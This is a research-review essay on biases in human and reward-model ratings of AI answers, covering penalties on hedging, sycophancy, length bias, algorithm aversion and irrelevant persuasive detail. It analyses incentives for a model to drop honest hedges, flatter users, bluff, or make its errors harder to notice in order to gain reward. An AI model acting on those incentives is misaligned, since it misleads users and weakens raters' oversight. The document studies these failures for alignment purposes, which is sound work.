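A second experiment suggests why. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries and showed them only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". The participants then chose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after either an emphatic or a plain opening, but only about 10% of the time after a hedge. People evidently take a plain statement as a confident one, so adding "I'm certain" makes little difference. Hosking and colleagues also instructed the model to be authoritative and persuasive, which may be why assertiveness had more effect in their experiment.

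A rater who cannot check an answer has reason to mark it down for hedging. When Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer multiple-choice exam questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. The penalty does harm in training, because the model can avoid it by dropping the hedge without correcting the answer.

The effect of hedges on reliance also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual people a similar task in English and in their other language. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where speakers hedge routinely. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, with hedges making up most of the confidence phrases it produced. A penalty for hedging measured on English data may therefore be larger or smaller in other languages.

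### Reward models and expressions of doubt

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a reward model that is capable of answering a question ought to score four possible replies to it:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct but hedged) ≥ r(wrong but hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

We can use this ranking to test both claims about plausible answers. If an unhedged wrong answer outscores the same answer with a hedge, that is a case of the weak form, and if it also outscores a hedged correct answer, it is a case of the strong form.

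The researchers ran this test on five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard benchmark, with questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. The hedge was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than not, so the weak form held for every model. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average. The strong form therefore held for a sizeable share of questions, but not for most of those the models could otherwise get right.

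Zhou and colleagues had already found a penalty of this kind in the oldest of the five models. They gave it questions about capital cities with replies that broke off before naming any city, so differences in correctness could not affect the score. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedges −1.86. This order is consistent with the human preference data, but the gap between plain and emphatic openings is strikingly large, given that human raters barely distinguished between them.

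Some reward models favour stated confidence, though human raters don't seem to. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses, one known to be better than the other, and added a random confidence score to each response. Given two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better response had a score between 0 and 3 and the worse one between 7 and 10, the models picked the worse one much more often than they did without the scores.

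Some of this error arises between the rating and the training reward, so raters are not responsible for all of it. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models seldom include explicit confidence scores, so a reward model has to extrapolate from what else it has learned about good answers. Better ratings of ordinary answers might not remove the resulting errors. Fein and colleagues also tested which confidence label (low, medium or high) each reward model scored highest when attached to the correct answer. The correlation between that label and whether the model could identify the correct answer ranged from almost zero to 0.35.

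### Hedges in the right places

If a model hedged only its wrong answers, a rater could reject every hedged answer. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much hedges help when they are placed perfectly and when they are placed according to the model's own uncertainty. They showed 210 people recorded moves from a puzzle game in which one player describes a piece and an AI model, which cannot see the target pattern, picks and places it. Most participants could not see the board and had to decide from the model's message whether to accept the move. The model had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

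One group read the model's original messages, which often repeated the player's vague description. Another group also got a precise description of the piece the model had picked. For a third group, the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which they could do only because they knew the answers. For a fourth, they added a hedge wherever the model's estimate of its uncertainty passed a threshold. The last two columns below show discriminability and criterion, calculated from the average acceptance rates.

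| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| With description | 79% | 57% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| With description, hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| With description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |

People who read the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. For the wrong moves whose messages the researchers hedged, acceptance fell to 34%, from 59% when people saw only a description, while acceptance of right moves barely changed. People who saw the hedged messages did about as well as another group who could see the board and accepted 65% of right moves and 30% of wrong ones.

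The model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to where hedges should go. Of the 42 moves it flagged, 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Acceptance of the 13 right moves dropped from 87% to 49%, while the drop for the 29 wrong ones was small enough to be chance. People accepted wrong moves without a hedge slightly more often than before, perhaps because they took the missing hedge as reassurance. Both kinds of hedging made people stricter by about the same amount, as measured by the criterion, but only the well-placed hedges clearly helped them tell right from wrong. The lower d′ in the bottom row, compared with descriptions alone, may be chance, so the safest reading is that hedges based on the model's uncertainty did not help.

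### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Someone who never gets feedback can still notice how often an advisor agrees with them. On a question with two possible answers, suppose that the judge is right with probability p and the advisor, independently, with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the judge is right 71% of the time, an advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with the judge in 63% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree in 54%. More agreement therefore suggests a better advisor, but only when the judge does better than chance. If the judge is right 40% of the time, perhaps because the questions involve popular misconceptions, the better advisor agrees in 44% of cases and the worse one in 48%. Agreement is also an unreliable sign of accuracy when the advisor knows what the judge thinks and adjusts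 the answer to fit, because their answers are then no longer independent.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people judge advisors by how often they agree with them, and that agreement counts for more when people are sure of their own answer. In their experiments, people who received no feedback were more influenced by an advisor who often agreed with them than by an equally accurate one who agreed less. Favouring the agreeable advisor in that situation does not mean getting less accurate advice.

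The thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* reports an experiment in which the advisor who agreed more often was less accurate. Fifty people judged which of two boxes held more dots, and got no feedback while they were getting to know two advisors. One advisor was right 80% of the time. The other was right only 64% of the time but agreed with them more often, about 80% of the time. Participants chose the accurate advisor in 54% of cases, which is not distinguishable from chance. About half of them had a clear preference, but they were split fairly evenly between the two advisors. This matches what Jaquiery and Yeung found with historical dates. These experiments don't support the strong form of the claim about agreement, because people without feedback favoured neither advisor overall.

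### Sycophancy in preference data

An AI model often knows what a user thinks because the user has said so. *Sycophancy* means telling people what they already believe or want to hear, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was too sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether human ratings encourage this behaviour. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful one, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a response, with the other features held constant.

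No feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the most influential. Truthfulness also raised the chance. A response that agrees with the user may also be correct, and the analysis can account for this only as far as GPT-4 could tell which response was more truthful. Raters also need not share the views of the "user" in the data, so they may have preferred agreement partly because they believe assistants should be agreeable, and not only because they took agreement as a sign of accuracy.

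Sharma and colleagues then tested the strong form more directly, with 266 misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, and asked for a comment. In the sun example, a sycophantic response agreed and said that NASA's cameras use filters that make the sun look white. One truthful response said only, "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." Another corrected the user and explained that the atmosphere makes the sun look yellow from Earth.

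The researchers scored all of these responses with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The sycophantic response scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. This is an almost pure example of the strong form, but a bare correction also doesn't help the user much, so its low score may not be entirely a mistake about the facts. Corrections with an explanation usually beat the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response won 45% of the time.

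Human raters compared only the sycophantic response and the explained correction. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the comparison deliberately difficult by using a reward model to help pick each sycophantic response from 4,096 drafts. For people, the strong form failed on average when the truth came with a good explanation, but it held in a minority of cases. Sharma and colleagues did not report how people would judge a well-argued falsehood against a bare correction, where the strong form is most likely to hold.

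Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, and then added a suggestion from the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored it above the right one on between 24% and 63% of questions. The oldest model favored wrong suggestions about as often as right ones (63% and 60%). The others distinguished them better, and the best favored 24% of wrong suggestions and 96% of right ones.

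A reward model's preference for agreement was also harder to remove than its penalty on hedging. Fein and colleagues took the difference between a model's average internal activity on hedged answers and on plain ones, and removed that component whenever the model scored an answer. This greatly reduced the penalty on hedging and left general accuracy almost unchanged. The same method did not work for agreement, because reducing the models' agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced their agreement with right ones or caused other problems. That makes sense if agreement with the user is often a sign of a good answer in the training data.

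### Length and polish

Raters find it hard to judge one quality of a text without being influenced by the others. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some texts with a different request from the one the model had answered. Crowdworkers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an early impression of a text, which then influences their answers to specific questions. Polish could likewise make a good first impression that leads raters to expect fewer errors.

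The evidence that polish stands in for accuracy is mixed, and supports at most the weak form of the claim. In the experiment with hidden instructions, complex language correlated with higher quality ratings (0.53) and made texts seem less repetitive than they were. But it did not make crowdworkers overlook more factual errors. They reported about as many in complex texts as in others, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. In the preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, good writing and clear structure ranked below both agreement with the user and truthfulness, and concision ranked near the bottom. The exact ranking changed with the details of the analysis, but polish does not seem to have been the main influence on raters.

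Reward models offer a cleaner test of length, because researchers can hold the content fixed. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and generated a wrong answer and a correct one, each about 180 words long, then had a model expand the correct answer to about 480 words. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length.

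The oldest reward model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length but usually picked the correct answer when it was longer, because it was rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite fault and picked the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this correction went too far. These models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a correct one only because the correct one was wordy, which is a case of the strong form with brevity as the misleading cue.

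Reward models are also sensitive to the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with others, and found that this correlated with its reward score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and writing style, which would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how responses ranked.

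Biases like these can be easy to detect yet reduce accuracy only slightly. In one test, the reward models picked the attempt they rated best out of 64 for each mathematics problem, and their choices were correct 62.1% of the time. After the researchers removed the component associated with length, this rose to 62.8%.

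## Distrust and overtrust of advice from machines

A rater usually knows before reading an answer that a machine wrote it, and this may affect the rating. Two well-known papers seem to report opposite effects: one describes *algorithm aversion*, in which people give advice less weight because it comes from a machine rather than a person, and the other describes *algorithm appreciation*, in which they give it more.

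### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing its errors

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read past students' application details and predicted how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made predictions. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each. A second group made 15 predictions themselves, with the same feedback, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

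Participants in every group would have done better, on average, by choosing the model. Their own errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on this task, and almost twice as large when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers. But people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human forecaster, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It was also true when participants chose between the model's predictions and another participant's.

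Confidence in the forecasting model fell each time people saw it perform. In the first study, confidence averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. The human forecaster made larger errors, but seeing them significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of four studies. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in humans who make the same mistake.

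The studies' own data complicate this account, because expectations fell for the human forecaster as well as for the model. In the largest study, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it expected 15. Expectations of the human forecaster also halved, from about 17 states to 8, among people who had tried the task themselves. The true figures were 6 for the model and 2 for humans. People noticed that humans were poor forecasters, but this did not make them significantly less willing to bet on one. They may have expected humans to improve, since they rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice.

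Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that a language model's persuasiveness depended on its track record more than a human advisor's did. But outside the laboratory, errors don't always reduce people's trust. Among the people surveyed in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% said that their experience of language models making things up had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. These answers are self-reported, and some of those who reported a significant loss had probably not known about the problem until the survey showed them an example.

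### Giving more weight to the same advice

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) kept the advice the same and changed only its stated source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. The estimate was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. Two more experiments used the same method with forecasts of songs' chart positions and of how attractive one person would find another. A fourth used the photograph again but attributed the human advice to a single participant.

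| Weight given to the advice | Labelled as from an algorithm | Labelled as from people |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight of a man, advice from one person | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a professional society for the study of judgment, to predict the result for romantic attraction. On average, they predicted that people would give the algorithm less weight.

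People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use too little of it. In another experiment, 671 people learned either that their advice came from one randomly chosen person or that an algorithm had based it on estimates from 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The best weight is about 0.5 for a single person's estimate and close to 1 for the combined estimate of 314 people, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

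The preference for algorithms weakened when people could rely on themselves instead. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues and asked 403 people, before anyone had made a prediction, whose estimate should determine their bonus. 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), but participants had more confidence in themselves (2.86) than in a stranger (2.53).

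The preference also depended on expertise. Seventy national security professionals and 301 lay people made the same weight estimate and three forecasts, such as whether the United Kingdom would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union before July 2017. The lay people relied more on advice from an algorithm, while the professionals relied little on advice from any source. The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it was labelled as human.

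### Errors, alternatives and tasks

The two papers' findings are consistent for people who have not yet seen an algorithm perform. Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on accuracy, and they point out that participants in the earlier studies who received no feedback had also either preferred the model or shown no clear preference. The apparent conflict is over how people respond after seeing an algorithm make errors.

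Newer evidence suggests that seeing an algorithm make errors does not always produce aversion. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, report two preregistered studies in which feedback showed participants that an algorithm was good but not perfect. Participants still discounted its advice less than identical advice labelled as human. The feedback may have reduced trust in the algorithm without bringing it below trust in a human. The response format may also matter. Dietvorst and colleagues made participants choose one forecaster for all the predictions that counted, so a small loss of confidence could reverse the choice. In a judge-advisor task, the same loss would only make someone shift their estimate slightly less towards the advice.

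When the alternative to a machine's advice is their own judgment, people may reject the advice because they overrate themselves rather than because they distrust machines.

According to *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people who choose between sources or rate how accurate they expect each to be often prefer algorithms for objective, quantitative tasks and humans for subjective ones. They may not follow these preferences when they use advice, since participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments relied more on the algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction.

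### Capability and personalisation

The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, tries to explain these differences by how capable people think AI is at a task compared with humans, and how much they think the task requires attention to an individual's circumstances. It combines 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated the situations in the studies on both factors.

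People preferred AI to humans by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (d = 0.27) when AI seemed more capable and the task did not seem to need personalisation. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people prefer AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples where they prefer a human. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, suggests that people see themselves as unique and doubt that AI can grasp their personal situation.

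This account is also consistent with the effect of seeing a model make errors. Predicting airline traffic is impersonal, so people should prefer a model as long as they think it is more capable. Once they see it fail, they may no longer think so. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, reduced confidence in the model explained part, but not all, of the drop in how many people chose it.

The average effect is a poor guide to any single case. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that, after removing outliers, 80% of new studies of impersonal tasks where AI seems capable would find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes mild aversion. It also reports that people on average preferred humans even for logical reasoning tasks that needed little personalisation (d = −0.20). An objective task is therefore not enough to make people prefer AI, and they must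 also believe that AI is better at it.

The studies in this meta-analysis date from 2022 or earlier, so most of their participants had never used a chatbot like today's. Attitudes appear to have changed since. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers two decades of experiments on consumers, finds an average aversion of d = −0.21 that approaches zero in the most recent years. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, also find a small and shrinking reluctance to accept AI. Experiments that put different labels on the same text give more direct evidence about ratings, because being willing to use AI is different from judging what it has written.

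### Source labels and the rating of text

Some labels change ratings by a similar amount whoever wrote the text. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice written by humans and by a language model, with labels that did not always match the real source. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91 for overall quality and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The label's effect did not differ significantly between advice written by humans and advice written by the model.

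Labels had a larger effect in *Beauty Is Human* (2026), where poems were rated 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale when they were attributed to human poets instead of an AI program. But *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labels had no reliable effect on how much 254 readers enjoyed very short stories or how original they found them, although readers believed that the stories labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write.

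Poems and stories have no right answer, but *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested source labels on arguments whose quality experts had checked. Each of 505 participants read 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Participants saw one of four source labels or none, and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5.

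| Source label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was therefore about 1.3 points with an AI label but only about 0.5 with a human label. The AI label did not make people noticeably stricter or more lenient than no label, but the human label made them worse at telling good arguments from bad. People who saw the human label also spent less time on the task, about 25 minutes compared with 28, which suggests that they checked less carefully. In signal detection terms, the human label appears to have reduced discriminability as well as lowering the criterion, although the researchers calculated neither measure.

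This is encouraging for raters who know they are judging a machine. But the participants had just read a short introduction to logical fallacies, and readers can spot a fallacy in a short comment from the text alone. The experiment does not show how a label affects someone judging a claim that requires outside knowledge to check.

The three AI models that judged the same comments gave similar ratings under all the labels. Other tests have found that AI judges respond to the source, though inconsistently. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with various tasks, and every model rated the experts higher on average. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from each source and asked them to bet on one source. In half of the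 trials, the human was right 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%. These rates were swapped in the other half, so a perfect judge would have chosen each source half the time. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time. These results come from models available in mid-2024, so they may not hold for current ones.

### How a general leaning affects feedback

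None of these experiments trained a model on the ratings, so their consequences for training are a matter of inference.

Suppose that distrust of machines makes a rater stricter towards every AI answer by the same amount. If the hypothetical judge who accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones became stricter by 0.26 standard deviations, roughly the size of the label effect on advice, the judge would accept 72% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Approval of all the model's output would fall, but the gap between correct and wrong answers would barely change, from 40 points to 42. Training depends on that gap because it favours answers that score higher than the model's other answers.

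The change matters more if approval decides which answers a company uses. If half the answers are correct, the share of wrong ones among those approved falls from 33% to 30%, but the judge now rejects 28% of the correct answers instead of 20%. A rater who trusts machines too much would have the opposite effect. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments and found that interventions reduce aversion to algorithms, with an average effect of 0.23. But an intervention that only makes raters more willing to accept AI answers can harm oversight, because they will also accept more wrong ones.

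A bias that applies equally to all AI answers cancels out when raters compare two of them, but not when they compare an AI answer with one they believe a person wrote. If raters are as lenient towards human arguments as the participants in the fallacy experiment were, they might prefer a flawed human answer to a sound AI one.

A leaning for or against machine advice may also affect comparisons between two AI answers if one seems more human. Participants in *Beauty Is Human* who knew nothing about the source rated AI-written poems higher than human ones, 5.30 against 4.18, and more often thought they were written by humans. They rated poems they believed were human 0.89 points higher than those they attributed to AI. They gave their ratings before guessing the source, so they may have assumed that the poems they liked were human. If the belief also raises the rating, training could reward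 a human-sounding style regardless of accuracy. Raters who know that both answers come from a machine should be less susceptible.

### The penalty on visible errors

Raters can only penalise the errors they notice. Suppose model X gets 20% of its answers wrong and raters notice three quarters of these errors, while model Y gets 30% wrong and raters notice a quarter. If raters reject an answer only when they notice an error, they reject 15% of X's answers and 7.5% of Y's. Y earns more approval despite being less accurate, even though raters have not overreacted to the errors they noticed.

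To see what overreaction adds, consider a model that doesn't know the answer to a question. Admitting this costs it *a* points of reward. If it bluffs instead, a rater notices the error with probability *v* and deducts *k* points, so the expected cost is *kv*. Bluffing is the better choice when

v < a / k

If raters deduct 1 point for an admission and 2 for an error they notice, bluffing scores better on average when they notice fewer than half of the errors. If they overreact and deduct 4 points for an error, bluffing scores better only when they notice fewer than a quarter. Harsh penalties therefore discourage bluffing where errors are fairly easy to see, but they don't deter errors that nobody notices, and they increase the reward for making errors harder to notice. Reducing the chance of detection from 40% to 20% gains the model an average of 0.4 points with the milder penalty and 0.8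 with the harsher one. With the harsher penalty, it also cuts the average loss from bluffing from 1.6 points to 0.8, which is less than the 1 point lost by an admission.

Raters don't always punish errors this heavily. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment penalised refusals more than factual errors, so *a* was larger than *k*, and bluffing would have earned higher ratings than refusing even if raters had noticed every error.

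Which errors people notice depends on what they know, and the errors they notice most easily may also reduce their trust in a model the most. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people thought a model less accurate after it failed on an easy task than after it failed on a hard one. A rater might therefore mark down a sound medical explanation for an arithmetic slip and approve another that gets the pharmacology wrong. Training on such ratings would then remove obvious slips first, and the remaining errors would be harder for the same raters to find.

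The aversion Dietvorst and colleagues observed may not carry over to raters. Their participants saw the true result after every prediction and decided whether to rely on the same forecaster again. A rater usually gets no such feedback and judges one answer at a time. Raters seem most likely to overreact to an error within a long answer or conversation, where an early slip can lower the rating of everything that follows. An error could also lower the ratings of a model's other answers if raters know which model wrote each one. If they don't know, the error may instead make them suspicious of all AI output, which would again cancel out when they compare AI answers with each other.

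### Experts who reject correct answers

Experts should notice more errors, but they may also reject more good reasoning. The national security professionals lost accuracy by ignoring useful advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice from AI, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to accept incorrect advice. When experts ignore correct advice because they distrust AI, they don't approve the correct answer.

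Expert ratings can still be better overall. Suppose an expert has a discriminability of 1.6, compared with 1.09 for the judge above, but a strict criterion of 0.4. The expert accepts 66% of correct answers and 12% of wrong ones. The gap between these rates is 54 points, compared with 40 for the other judge, so the expert's approvals are a better training signal. When comparing a correct answer with a wrong one, strictness has no effect, and the expert would choose the correct answer 87% of the time and the other judge 78%.

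This calculation assumes that the expert is equally strict with every answer, but the radiologists were especially likely to dismiss advice that contradicted their own diagnosis. A rater with this bias could prefer a wrong answer that agrees with their mistaken opinion to a correct one that contradicts it, and comparing the two side by side would not remove the bias.

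## Why reasons persuade, and when people tell good ones from bad

Most of the advisors in the experiments so far gave an estimate without an argument. An argument gives a judge something to examine, but it can also persuade people who never examine it. In some psychology experiments, even an empty or irrelevant reason made a request or an explanation more appealing. In others, ordinary people, including ten-year-olds, usually recognised the better argument.

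### Empty reasons at the photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on empty reasons. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier in a New York university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or one that told them nothing new ("because I have to make copies"). The request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

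| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large request | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason for it. When the favour is more inconvenient, they start to consider the content of the reason, and an empty one no longer persuades them.

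Later writers usually leave out the large requests. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted almost any statement in the form of an explanation. Gelman also criticises a business book that treats "because" as a magic word. With both sizes of request combined, 38% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 63% with a real one. The empty reason raised agreement about half as much as the real one, and that increase (12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11) could easily be chance.

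The result for small favours depends on a difference of five people, 14 out of 15 versus 9 out of 15. The difference is statistically significant, but Gelman points out that the researchers could have made many other comparisons. The experiment is also too small to show that empty reasons work better for small favours than for large ones. The estimated difference between the two effects is 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 19.

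Attempts to repeat the result have had little success. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) ran three more photocopier experiments and found that the content of the reason mattered. People agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel sick. Her conditions and wording differed from the original, so these were not exact replications. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the study famous.

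The study is also weak evidence about belief, because people can let a stranger go first without being convinced of anything. Experiments in which people rate explanations are closer to a rater's task.

### The appeal of irrelevant scientific detail

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants read versions that also referred to brain scans and the frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, but these references explained nothing further.

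Novices and students in a neuroscience class rated bad explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience. Experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when it was added. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested whether other sciences have the same appeal. They arranged six fields in order, from social science through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics, and added irrelevant detail from the next field in that order to explanations. In one example, male lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The good explanation is that they are defending territory against rivals. The bad one is that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. Either could end with a sentence linking aggression to testosterone. Experts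 had confirmed that this sentence added nothing to the explanation.

The 259 participants each rated 12 explanations from −3 to 3. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, a gap of 1.23 points. Irrelevant detail added only 0.22 points on average. When each field was considered on its own, the effect of irrelevant detail was statistically significant only in psychology. In social science, explanations with added psychology scored lower than those without it.

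The 147 participants recruited online were more easily influenced than the students:

| Average rating by online participants | Without irrelevant detail | With irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| Bad explanation | 0.52 | 0.99 |

For these people, the detail narrowed the gap between good and bad explanations from 1.19 points to 0.81. When only the bad explanation had the detail, the gap was 0.72. The detail made bad explanations more attractive, as the weak form predicts, but the strong form fails on average because plain good explanations still scored higher than bad ones with the detail. Weisberg told Patrick Ammerman of Penn Today that the most consistent finding is that people can tell good explanations from bad.

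However, the ratings of good and bad explanations overlap a lot, which the averages don't show. If the ratings roughly follow a normal curve, their spread implies that a random rating of a good explanation is higher than a random rating of a bad one only about 70% of the time. Part of this overlap exists because some people give higher ratings than others, so a single person comparing two explanations might do better.

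Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, had people compare good and bad explanations directly. According to the summary in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people generally picked the good explanation, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. This is the closest these experiments come to the strong form, but it shows that people lost their preference for the good explanation, not that they preferred the bad one. Any mention of the brain had the same effect, even without neuroscience jargon.

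#### What held up in later studies

The effect of irrelevant neuroscience has replicated much better than the photocopier result. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people, ranging from some without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise grew. Unlike the original study, the replication did not find that irrelevant neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones.

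They also ran a simplified version in lectures from 2008 to 2022, with 887 students and only the curse of knowledge as an example. These students liked the good explanation best when it included no neuroscience. Results varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students, so smaller studies in this field may be unreliable.

Väth and colleagues were struck by how little people distinguished good explanations from bad ones. In the online experiment, good explanations averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3, and bad ones averaged 0.20, although the bad ones were restatements that explained nothing. Expertise did not significantly widen the gap, and some experts with years in academia gave the bad explanations two or three points. Experts did better in a 2019 study that Väth and colleagues cite, giving good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. It is therefore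 unclear how much expertise helps beyond making people less impressed by brain science.

A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on people's judgments. The effect was stronger when people could compare the same material with and without neuroscience. The neuroscience also had more effect on how satisfied people felt, or how well they thought they understood, than on how convincing they found a text or what verdict they would reach as jurors. Raters may therefore be easier to influence when they judge whether an explanation is satisfying than when they judge whether the answer is right.

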